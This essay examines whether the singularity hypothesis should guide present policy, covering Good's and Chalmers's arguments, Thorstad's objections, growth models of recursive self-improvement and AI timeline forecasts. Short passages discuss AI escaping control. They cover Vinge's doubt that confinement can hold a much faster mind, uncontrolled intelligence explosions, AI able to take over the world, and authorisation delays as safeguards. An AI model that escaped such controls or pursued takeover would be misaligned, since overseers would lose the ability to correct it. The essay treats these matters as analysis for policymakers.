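# Does the Singularity hypothesis guide present action? Takeoff forecasts, no-regret policies and the case for work on AI, biotechnology and brain-computer interfaces

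## The singularity hypothesis and the question of what to do about it

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that artificial agents able to improve themselves would quickly become far more intelligent than humans and transform human affairs. This would happen through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. The word "singularity" is older than the hypothesis. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In 1983 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in print for the arrival of superhuman minds.

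People still use the word "singularity" loosely. Some mean only that technology changes ever faster and that nobody can tell where it leads. Others mean literally that speed and intelligence go to infinity. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes the core sense to be a moderate one between these, an intelligence explosion that happens because machines design better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Another philosopher, Thorstad (2024), thinks the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis lack support, but he gives a useful breakdown of it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. This growth will end in a break in human history, after which agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people will control human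 destiny.

Nobody knows whether or when this will happen, so it is unclear whether the hypothesis can guide what people do today.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many writers date to 1965, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
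2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human can. If humans designed it, then it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is in the same position with respect to its own successor, and so on, and human intelligence is soon far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Quotations of the passage often leave out this condition. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the four steps do not depend on it.

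Good also concluded that people should hurry to build an ultraintelligent machine. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Many later writers who accept his argument worry about building such a machine quickly.

### Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence

Good wrote about machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, widened the argument to any mind greater than a human one, and listed four ways in which such a mind might come about:

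- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that one could fairably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

This list is why discussions of the singularity group AI, biotechnology and brain-computer interfaces (devices that record or stimulate brain activity and link it to a computer). Good's argument depends on the ability to design better minds, and the first designer with more than human ability might be a person with altered genes or an implant rather than a machine. Vinge noted that computers, networks and interfaces all depend largely on better hardware. He extended the hardware trend to estimate a date,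 and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Progress in biology does not depend on that trend, so his estimate tells us little about when the biological route might succeed.

Vinge called the routes through people "intelligence amplification", a term he used broadly enough to include a PhD with a good workstation and the early internet. Here, "human intelligence amplification" means only raising human cognitive ability itself by biological or technical means. Vinge suspected that amplification would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He thought a link of even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients and might not need precise placement in the brain. Tapping the optic nerve might give around a million bits per second, but would require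 an enormous web of electrodes and detailed knowledge of how vision is wired.

Chalmers thinks a superhuman mind that began as a human might be safer than one built from scratch, because it would be likely to keep basic human values, which are imperfect in ways that people understand well. Vinge had hoped so too, but changed his mind. One of his early readers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, so a mind built from scratch could turn out more benign than an enhanced human. Neither had evidence to settle the matter, but their disagreement affects the choice between technologies, because anyone who backs enhancement as the safe route is assuming that Chalmers is right.

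Chalmers also doubts that amplification could take an intelligence explosion very far. An enhanced person might find further enhancements that ordinary people would miss, which could start the feedback. But biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may impose limits, so he expects enhancement that keeps a biological core to be at best the first stage of an explosion.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

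"The singularity is coming" can mean at least four things:

1. Human-level AI will come.
2. An intelligence explosion will follow it.
3. The explosion will be fast.
4. How it turns out depends on what people do beforehand.

It is possible to believe any one of these and reject the next, and they call for quite different evidence.

Chalmers argues carefully that human-level AI will arrive and that an intelligence explosion will follow. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+.

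For the arrival of AI he offers two arguments. The brain is a machine, and people will in time be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so designers who do have foresight should manage it faster. The step to AI+ rests on the method. Someone who creates AI with a learning algorithm can improve the algorithm or run it for longer, whereas someone who copies a brain perfectly has no obvious next move. (Chalmers expects that brain copies would nonetheless help researchers to find a method they can extend.)

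The step from AI+ to AI++ repeats Good's argument. Chalmers shows that it assumes what he calls a proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total increase never exceeds about 21%, and human-level AI does not lead to an explosion.

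Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days and moderate if it lasts months or years, and thinks takeoff is highly likely to be one or the other. Chalmers's conclusion could be true even if takeoff lasted decades. By "before long" he means within centuries and by "soon after" he means within decades, although he does not think "within years" unreasonable.

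To get something quicker, he must also assume that the machines doing the designing run on ever faster hardware. In the extreme version, processing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' subjective working time. The first doubling after human-level AI takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, so the total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years. Physical limits rule out endless doubling, but even a truncated series would leave onlookers very little time to respond.

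The singularity hypothesis relies on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The term includes cases in which humans still take part, which matters for interpreting the announcements by several heads of AI companies in 2026 that the singularity had begun. Sam Altman of OpenAI made his on a podcast in July, but the journalist Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that Altman had been more careful in an essay a year earlier. There he described a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement and said that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code with full autonomy. Bostrom, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, sees "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems but says that they still lack continual learning. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, puts the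 world in the early stages of the singularity. He co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so he has both inside knowledge and a stake in the answer. AI systems now help to build their successors, which is evidence that the feedback has started. The announcements don't establish whether it grows stronger with each round, which is the question that the proportionality thesis raises.

The remaining claim, about what people do beforehand, gets the least argument and matters most for action. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, come closest to stating it. They argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that if it comes there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Their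 recommendations aim to raise the odds of a controlled explosion relative to an uncontrolled one. In effect, they give advice about the order of events rather than the date, as Good did, and want work on AI safety to run ahead of work on capability so that the first superhuman system is a safe one.

Still, even if control would make an enormous difference, people may not be able to bring it about by starting now. Chalmers suggests giving the early systems values that they would pass on to the systems they design, but concedes that it is "far from clear" that people will be in a position to impose such constraints, since commercial and military competition pushes them to ignore the constraints. Vinge was gloomier. He thought physical confinement hopeless against a mind that thinks a million times faster than its guards, and he expected that any country that banned the technology would merely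 ensure that another got it first. But he still thought that because people set the process off, they have some freedom over its initial conditions.

A broader version of this claim does not depend on keeping one machine under control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, starts from AI that speeds up research enough to fit a century of technological progress into a few years. Governments would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession about new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that run on AI, claims to resources in space and the moral standing of digital beings. Such AI would be transformative, meaning that it would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. AI could be transformative without a runaway explosion, and some preparations for an explosion might be worth making even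 if none occurs.

### When a forecast guides action

Someone could accept some or all of this and still have no reason to act differently. A forecast guides action only if believing it changes which available option is best.

Suppose a foundation has enough money for one of two projects, a vaccine or a method for checking whether AI systems follow their instructions. If one project does more good whether or not a singularity happens, the foundation can fund it without estimating how likely a singularity is. The hypothesis matters to the foundation only if the better project depends on whether a singularity happens, and even then only if a singularity is probable enough to change the choice.

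It helps to separate the four claims because different decisions depend on different ones. A government that expects a takeoff lasting decades can reasonably put off some of its rules until it has watched the early stages. If it expects a takeoff of days, it can count only on rules already in place. A programme to raise human intelligence by genetic means has a long lead time, because the children have to grow up before it has a useful effect, so its value as a preparation for superhuman AI depends heavily on when human-level AI arrives. And being sure of the explosion gives a person no reason to prefer one safety project to another if they think that nothing done beforehand can affect it.

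Chalmers argues that if there is even a small chance of a singularity, people need to think hard about what form it will take and how to improve the outcome. That seems right, because thinking takes few resources and a small chance of something so large can justify it. But his argument does not settle whether a costly programme is justified, or which one. Good, Muehlhauser and Salamon all took an intelligence explosion seriously, yet they reached the two different practical conclusions already described. Good wanted the machine early because he thought human survival required it, while Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted safety work to come first because they thought an uncontrolled explosion could ruin everything. Raising everyone's confidence in the explosion would not reconcile these recommendations. Vinge ran into the same difficulty when he compared the start of the singularity to the start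 of an avalanche. He wrote that small things can set one off, but that it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge is.

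## What models of an intelligence explosion show

Chalmers argues that whether human-level AI leads to an explosion depends on how large each generation's improvement is compared with the previous one's. Economists who study AI progress express this question as an equation. Nobody can tell from the equation whether an explosion will happen, but it shows which quantities matter and how sensitive the answer is to them.

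### The growth equation

Let A stand for the capability of AI systems. Because AI systems do some of the research that improves AI, the speed at which A rises depends on A itself. Modellers usually write this as

dA/dt = k × A^r

where k is a constant and r is the strength of the feedback. If r = 1, a doubling of A doubles the speed of improvement, so A grows by the same percentage every year. If r is above 1, a doubling of A more than doubles the speed, and the percentage growth rate keeps rising. If r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises.

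To find out how long an explosion would take, measure A in multiples of today's level, so that A = 1 now. Then k is simply today's growth rate; call it g. At level A, capability rises at a speed of g × A^r, so a small gain dA takes a time of dA/(g × A^r). Now add up these times from A = 1 to infinity. The integral of A^(−r) over that range is 1/(r − 1) for any r above 1, so the total time is

T = 1/((r − 1) × g)

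If r is 1 or less, the integral has no limit, and A never becomes infinite.

Suppose that g is 0.7 a year, so that capability doubles about once a year at today's rate. At r = 1.5, T is 1/(0.5 × 0.7), or about 2.9 years. The first doubling takes ten months, the next seven and the next five. Each is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many fit into 2.9 years. At r = 1.1, T is about 14 years. At r = 1, there is no explosion. The table gives A as a multiple of today's level.

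| r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 2.8 years | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 | never |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 7.1 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 8.9 | after about 14 years |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | 11 | 2,500 | after about 2.9 years |

After one year, the r = 1 and r = 1.1 curves differ by less than 3%. Nobody can measure AI capability precisely enough to detect that difference, even though only the r = 1.1 curve leads to an explosion.

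Hardly anyone who uses the equation expects capability to become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) treats T as a date before which something outside the model, such as a ceiling on intelligence, must take over. The equation could fit well while capability rises by many orders of magnitude, or it could stop fitting early. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which world population grew along this kind of curve and became infinite by 2026. Population did grow exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, but then growth slowed.

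### Where the exponent comes from

The value of r need not be a guess. Recent modellers derive it from semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain how research drives technology. His central equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. A therefore has an exponent of 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows if L stays fixed. On this theory, human societies have kept technology growing by adding researchers.

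AI changes what L can do. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as humans, and let A measure how efficiently they use computing power, or "compute". Then the number of AI researchers is L = C × A, where C is the amount of compute, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. So r exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which means the help from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the ideas. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, r is 1.2 and there is an explosion. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.9 and progress fizzles out.

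In this model, the quantity of research labour explodes. Ord points out that because A measures efficiency, the model describes a growing number of AI researchers but no rise in their intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, similarly distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources. A million copies of a good engineer could do an enormous amount of engineering without necessarily being able to do work that is beyond any engineer.

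### Explosive growth without a singularity

With a fixed exponent r, any growth faster than exponential ends in a mathematical singularity, meaning that A passes every level before a finite date. Ord shows that this result is specific to this equation. If dA/dt = A × log(A), for example, the percentage growth rate keeps rising but A never becomes infinite. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from each other's work. Ord concedes that a small change in the returns would move the growth into another category, so this exception would matter little on its own.

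His more important result is that there is no singularity if the time it takes to go round the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time, always exceeds some minimum. In the growth equation, every tiny gain feeds back at once, but real AI systems improve in steps, because someone or something has to design, train and test the next system before it can contribute. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of steps fit in before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite, however large the gains.

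A singularity requires the generation time to shrink fast enough that infinitely many steps take a finite total time. Chalmers's hardware argument, with doublings after two years, one year, six months and so on, meets this condition. If the nth step takes 1/n years, the condition fails because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so even multiplying A by 2^A at every step produces no singularity. If the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 years, adding only 1/n to A at each step is enough to produce one, provided that the steps can continue for ever.

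If improvements arrive only every six months, when a new model replaces the old one, A no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but it still grows very quickly. With r = 1.5 and g = 0.7 again, A is about 15 times today's level after three years, by which time the continuous version has already become infinite. After five years it is about 4,900 times today's level. A government watching this would have gained perhaps two years.

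Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. They range from decades for a successor to today's chip-printing technology, through months for a better way to train a model, to seconds for changes to the software around a model. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would soon run out of improvements. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate, and slow down as capability nears some ceiling. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only sped up research tenfold and didn't change the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

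He also argues that measurements taken today can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Whether one occurs depends on the returns at every future level of capability, and these may be higher or lower than today's. Suppose that a measure of intelligence, A, grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never becomes infinite, even though the early data resemble the approach to a singularity. A measured r above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 is evidence against, but this evidence is weaker than the growth equation implies.

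The choice of measure can also mislead. If a system's average time between failures goes to infinity, the system has only become perfectly reliable at the tasks in question. Ord has the same worry about the time horizon, a popular measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is roughly the length of task an AI system can complete, measured in human working time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at one kind of computer work but could still be poor at learning or invention.

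### How strong the loop is now

The present strength of the loop is still worth estimating, and nine economists and AI researchers have tried. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It happens when the product of three quantities is above 1:

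- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort (algorithmic efficiency means how little compute it takes to reach a given capability)
- the response of research effort to AI capability
- the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly triple every year, so the return to research is about 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. If each point raised research productivity by about 15%, the 1% gain would lead to another 1% gain, and the loop would just sustain itself. They estimate from AI engineers' reports of their own speed-ups that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents came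 out. At 9%, a 1% gain leads to a further gain of only about 0.6%, so the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration, although they think it has been getting stronger.

I would not lean on the gap between 9% and 15%.

Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from 2.5-fold, for one stage of training at the largest scale, to tenfold for the whole process. Using tenfold in the paper's formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. But research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% figure is based on what engineers say about their own productivity. In a note from METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose"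 and say that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

A cross-check in the paper suggests a weaker feedback loop. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of the budget spent on running AI systems, multiplied by a factor that earlier studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, running AI systems would have to take up about half of all research spending before the loop sustained itself, and at 0.15 no share would be enough. The 9% estimate would imply that the share is already between 30% and 60%, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low, so either the factor is out of date or the engineers overstate their gains. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but it is probably rising fast. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending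 on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

Direct tests of AI systems as researchers have given modest results. In one test, reported by The Decoder, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 of compute, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and cites several researchers who think that agents so far reach only the low-hanging fruit.

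If that is right, AI progress might come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so AI can at most double its speed. Once AI has used up such gains, the parts of the process that it can't improve limit the speed of progress. They also describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at AI research and other easily checked tasks while the abilities that matter to the wider economy lag behind. However, their calibration leaves out a financial feedback loop, in which better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips and data. That loop is slower, but it strengthens the overall feedback.

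### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis is mostly about what happens after the early gains. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence and that research on it may go quickly for a while, but he doubts that the growth can last through the many orders of magnitude the hypothesis requires.

One reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies won approval for over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so chip makers needed more money and people to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad argues that this difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so AI systems that do research will face it too.

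The best reply comes from a commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper, who points out that the standard growth models already contain strong diminishing returns and still produce explosive growth, as long as AI can replace human workers and the proceeds can pay for more AI workers. This again depends on how λ compares with β. Another commenter answers that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, but lists them among several reasons for doubt and asks for a positive argument strong enough to outweigh them all. I think the equation shows that both are right, because harder ideas reduce r, but whether they bring it below 1 depends on the parameter values.

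Thorstad's next objection is that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If a tenth of an algorithm can't be sped up, the whole can become at most ten times faster. A commenter replies that the inputs to AI research can substitute for one another, so a company short of data can use more compute to produce it or look for algorithms that need less. It is unclear how far this goes, and Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well compute and researchers substitute for each other was inconclusive. But Thorstad's example still allows a tenfold speed-up, which Ord considers dangerous in AI research. Even if a bottleneck refuted the singularity hypothesis, governments could still have to handle a decade of progress every year.

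Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponentially more compute brought only linear gains. Ord replies that Elo ratings in chess and Go are logarithms of players' underlying strength, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether growth is linear or exponential therefore depends partly on the scale, but switching between a measure and its logarithm doesn't change whether growth reaches a singularity. Ord's reply doesn't obviously apply to weather forecasts, and Thorstad can fairly ask what "a thousand times more intelligent"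 would mean.

Thorstad is most persuasive when he criticizes the arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by noting that Alan Turing, with only slightly more design ability than an average person, could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Some of Turing's contemporaries were also probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Bostrom assumes that each gain in intelligence makes the next one proportionately easier, which amounts to setting r = 2. He defends this by supposing that computer systems had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. But the effort was far from constant, as the eighteen-fold fall in research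 productivity shows.

One commenter asks what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would satisfy Thorstad. Estimates like those by Cunningham and colleagues seem a fair answer, because they test the feedback directly instead of reasoning from Turing or transistors. At present they support Thorstad's view, though not by a margin that anyone should rely on. The same commenter argues that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, so much greater intelligence is possible. That may be true, but it doesn't show how fast AI would improve.

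### Experiments in the physical world

Some of Thorstad's bottlenecks are physical, because companies have to mine materials, build factories and generate power. Luuk (2026) bases the argument of *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* on delays of this kind. A more intelligent system can choose better hypotheses to test, but it still has to wait for the results. Archimedes could not have worked out relativity, however clever he was, because it depended on centuries of later mathematics and observation. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

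Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent searches a pool of hypotheses. Only a few are productive, and every test takes a fixed time. Intelligence is the probability β that the agent picks the best hypothesis available instead of choosing at random. If a fraction p of the pool is productive, the chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β) × p. When p is tiny, this chance is close to β, so an agent with β = 1 makes progress at most ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1. When Luuk made each test take 100 times as long, to represent physical rather than digital experiments, even the agent with β = 1 took about 95 times as long to finish.

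The limit follows from Luuk's assumptions that each test takes a fixed time and that intelligence is a probability, which can't exceed 1. A brilliant scientist might design one experiment that replaces twenty, or learn more than others from old data, but the simulation doesn't allow for either. Luuk says that it is not an empirical model of real AI systems. The historical examples support his view better than the simulation does, and they make it hard to believe that AI could develop new physical technologies within days.

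He accepts that purely digital work is an exception, since trial and error there can run quickly and in parallel. Much of AI research is digital, so physical experiments would slow down new chips, medicines and weapons without necessarily slowing the improvement of AI software, though training a large model still takes months. Software could therefore improve very rapidly while its effects on the physical world arrive over years.

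### What a policymaker can take from the models

A government that waits for proof of an explosion will probably act too late. At r = 1.5 in the worked example, capability after one year is only about 20% higher than under ordinary exponential growth, and the curve goes to infinity less than two years later. If Ord is right, nobody can establish that an explosion is under way, so a rule that depends on that finding would never apply. Rules tied to the pace of progress or to particular capabilities are more practical, because people can at least observe those.

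A few companies have the most useful missing numbers. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Collecting these figures would cost little, and a sharp change in any of them would be informative, though no single figure is conclusive. Forecasts that give dates depend on the same numbers, many of which forecasters now have to guess.

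Officials should also plan for a speed-up in AI research rather than for infinite growth. If a law takes three years to pass and AI research is running at ten times its old pace, the field will have made thirty years' worth of progress at the old pace by the time the law passes. This is a reason to settle procedures and legal powers in advance, whether r is 1.2 or 0.9. Thorstad's doubts count against doing some other kinds of preparation now. If powerful AI is far off, later generations will know more and have more money to spend on the problem, and safety methods developed for today's systems may be useless for their replacements, as methods for the logic-based programs of earlier decades would be now.

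Luuk's simulation suggests a safeguard that doesn't depend on the value of r. When he added mandatory authorisation delays to some digital steps, the advantage of a highly intelligent agent over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because an agent that wastes no time on bad ideas spends a larger share of its time waiting for permission. He recommends physical keys and approval by more than one person for actions that affect critical infrastructure. Operators would have to install these checks before a fast takeoff began, and companies have a commercial incentive to remove them because they slow work down.

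## Forecasts of timing and the chance of a warning

To get a date from the growth equation, forecasters have to guess several of its numbers, and their dates range from next year to the next century. Some of this spread is real disagreement, and the rest arises because forecasters use similar names for different events.

### What each forecast is about

The AI Futures Project is a research group under Daniel Kokotajlo. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in the course of 2027. Its forecasts use three milestones:

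- An automated coder exists when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI to help them.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

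The group published its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so anyone who expects governments or companies to do so should expect later dates.

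Ord forecasts a different milestone in Forethought's spring 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. He estimates when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and will be powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five. Ord also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined 80% intervals ran from years to centuries.

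On the forecasting site Metaculus, which pools its members' predictions, the average predicted time to artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In July 2026 the site listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
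|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord, spring 2026 | AI that could take over and is doubling the rate of progress | median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
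| Erdil | full automation of remote work | median 2045 |

Some of these forecasts can be true together. A superhuman AI researcher could exist in 2028 while laboratories, factories and power stations hold back the rest of science until the late 2030s, the kind of delay Luuk describes. A government worried about job losses should therefore look at different rows of the table from one worried about runaway AI research.

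### Why a median misleads

Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's probability distribution from spring 2026 for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution is very wide, even though Kokotajlo is known for short timelines. The most likely year is 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030. He gave about a 10% chance that it would arrive within a year and about a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

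Someone who hears "the median is 2030" will probably imagine a range of a year or two on either side. Ord thinks a sensible policymaker who saw Kokotajlo's whole curve would conclude that he had no idea when it would happen. Ord concedes that this understates how informative the curve is, but it is a better summary than "four years".

Kokotajlo's curve put 28% of its probability in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A plan suited only to the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being made for the wrong one.

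Giving a forecast as a single year also makes some disagreements look bigger than they are. If one person says that AI could transform the world within three years and another says that 10 to 20 years is more likely, both are right on Ord's curve. The first is thinking about what would matter most if it happened, and the second about what will probably happen. Officials can also misuse the range of dates by picking whichever one they like. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

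### The revisions of November 2026

Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. A few years ago his median for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs was 2027, and he later pushed it back. In spring 2026 he brought forward his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report from a July interview that his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

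The group's method in August shows how much such dates depend on a few guesses. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2 at the time, that a doubling takes five months, and that an automated coder arrives at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If a doubling takes 3.5 months, as the group calculated from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the wait falls to 15 months.

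Even the starting value is in doubt. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in April 2026, while a METR study had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, a range METR thought too low because engineers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The AI Futures Project also derived dates from METR's time horizons and from company revenue, and it took the similar answers from all three methods as a mildly encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust.

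On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports the results of eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models now improve on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers a speedup of anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guesses that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

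Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone now speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. Kokotajlo had also put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

The group then estimated the new date in several ways. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending engineers' reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the August model and keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. This date deserves the least weight because those futures were very unlikely under the model, and if the model was wrong about 2026, it may be wrong about 2027 too. The group is still looking for the mistake.

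In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Yet their November estimate puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Both could be true if AI research is accelerating faster than the results show, but one of the measurements may be wrong.

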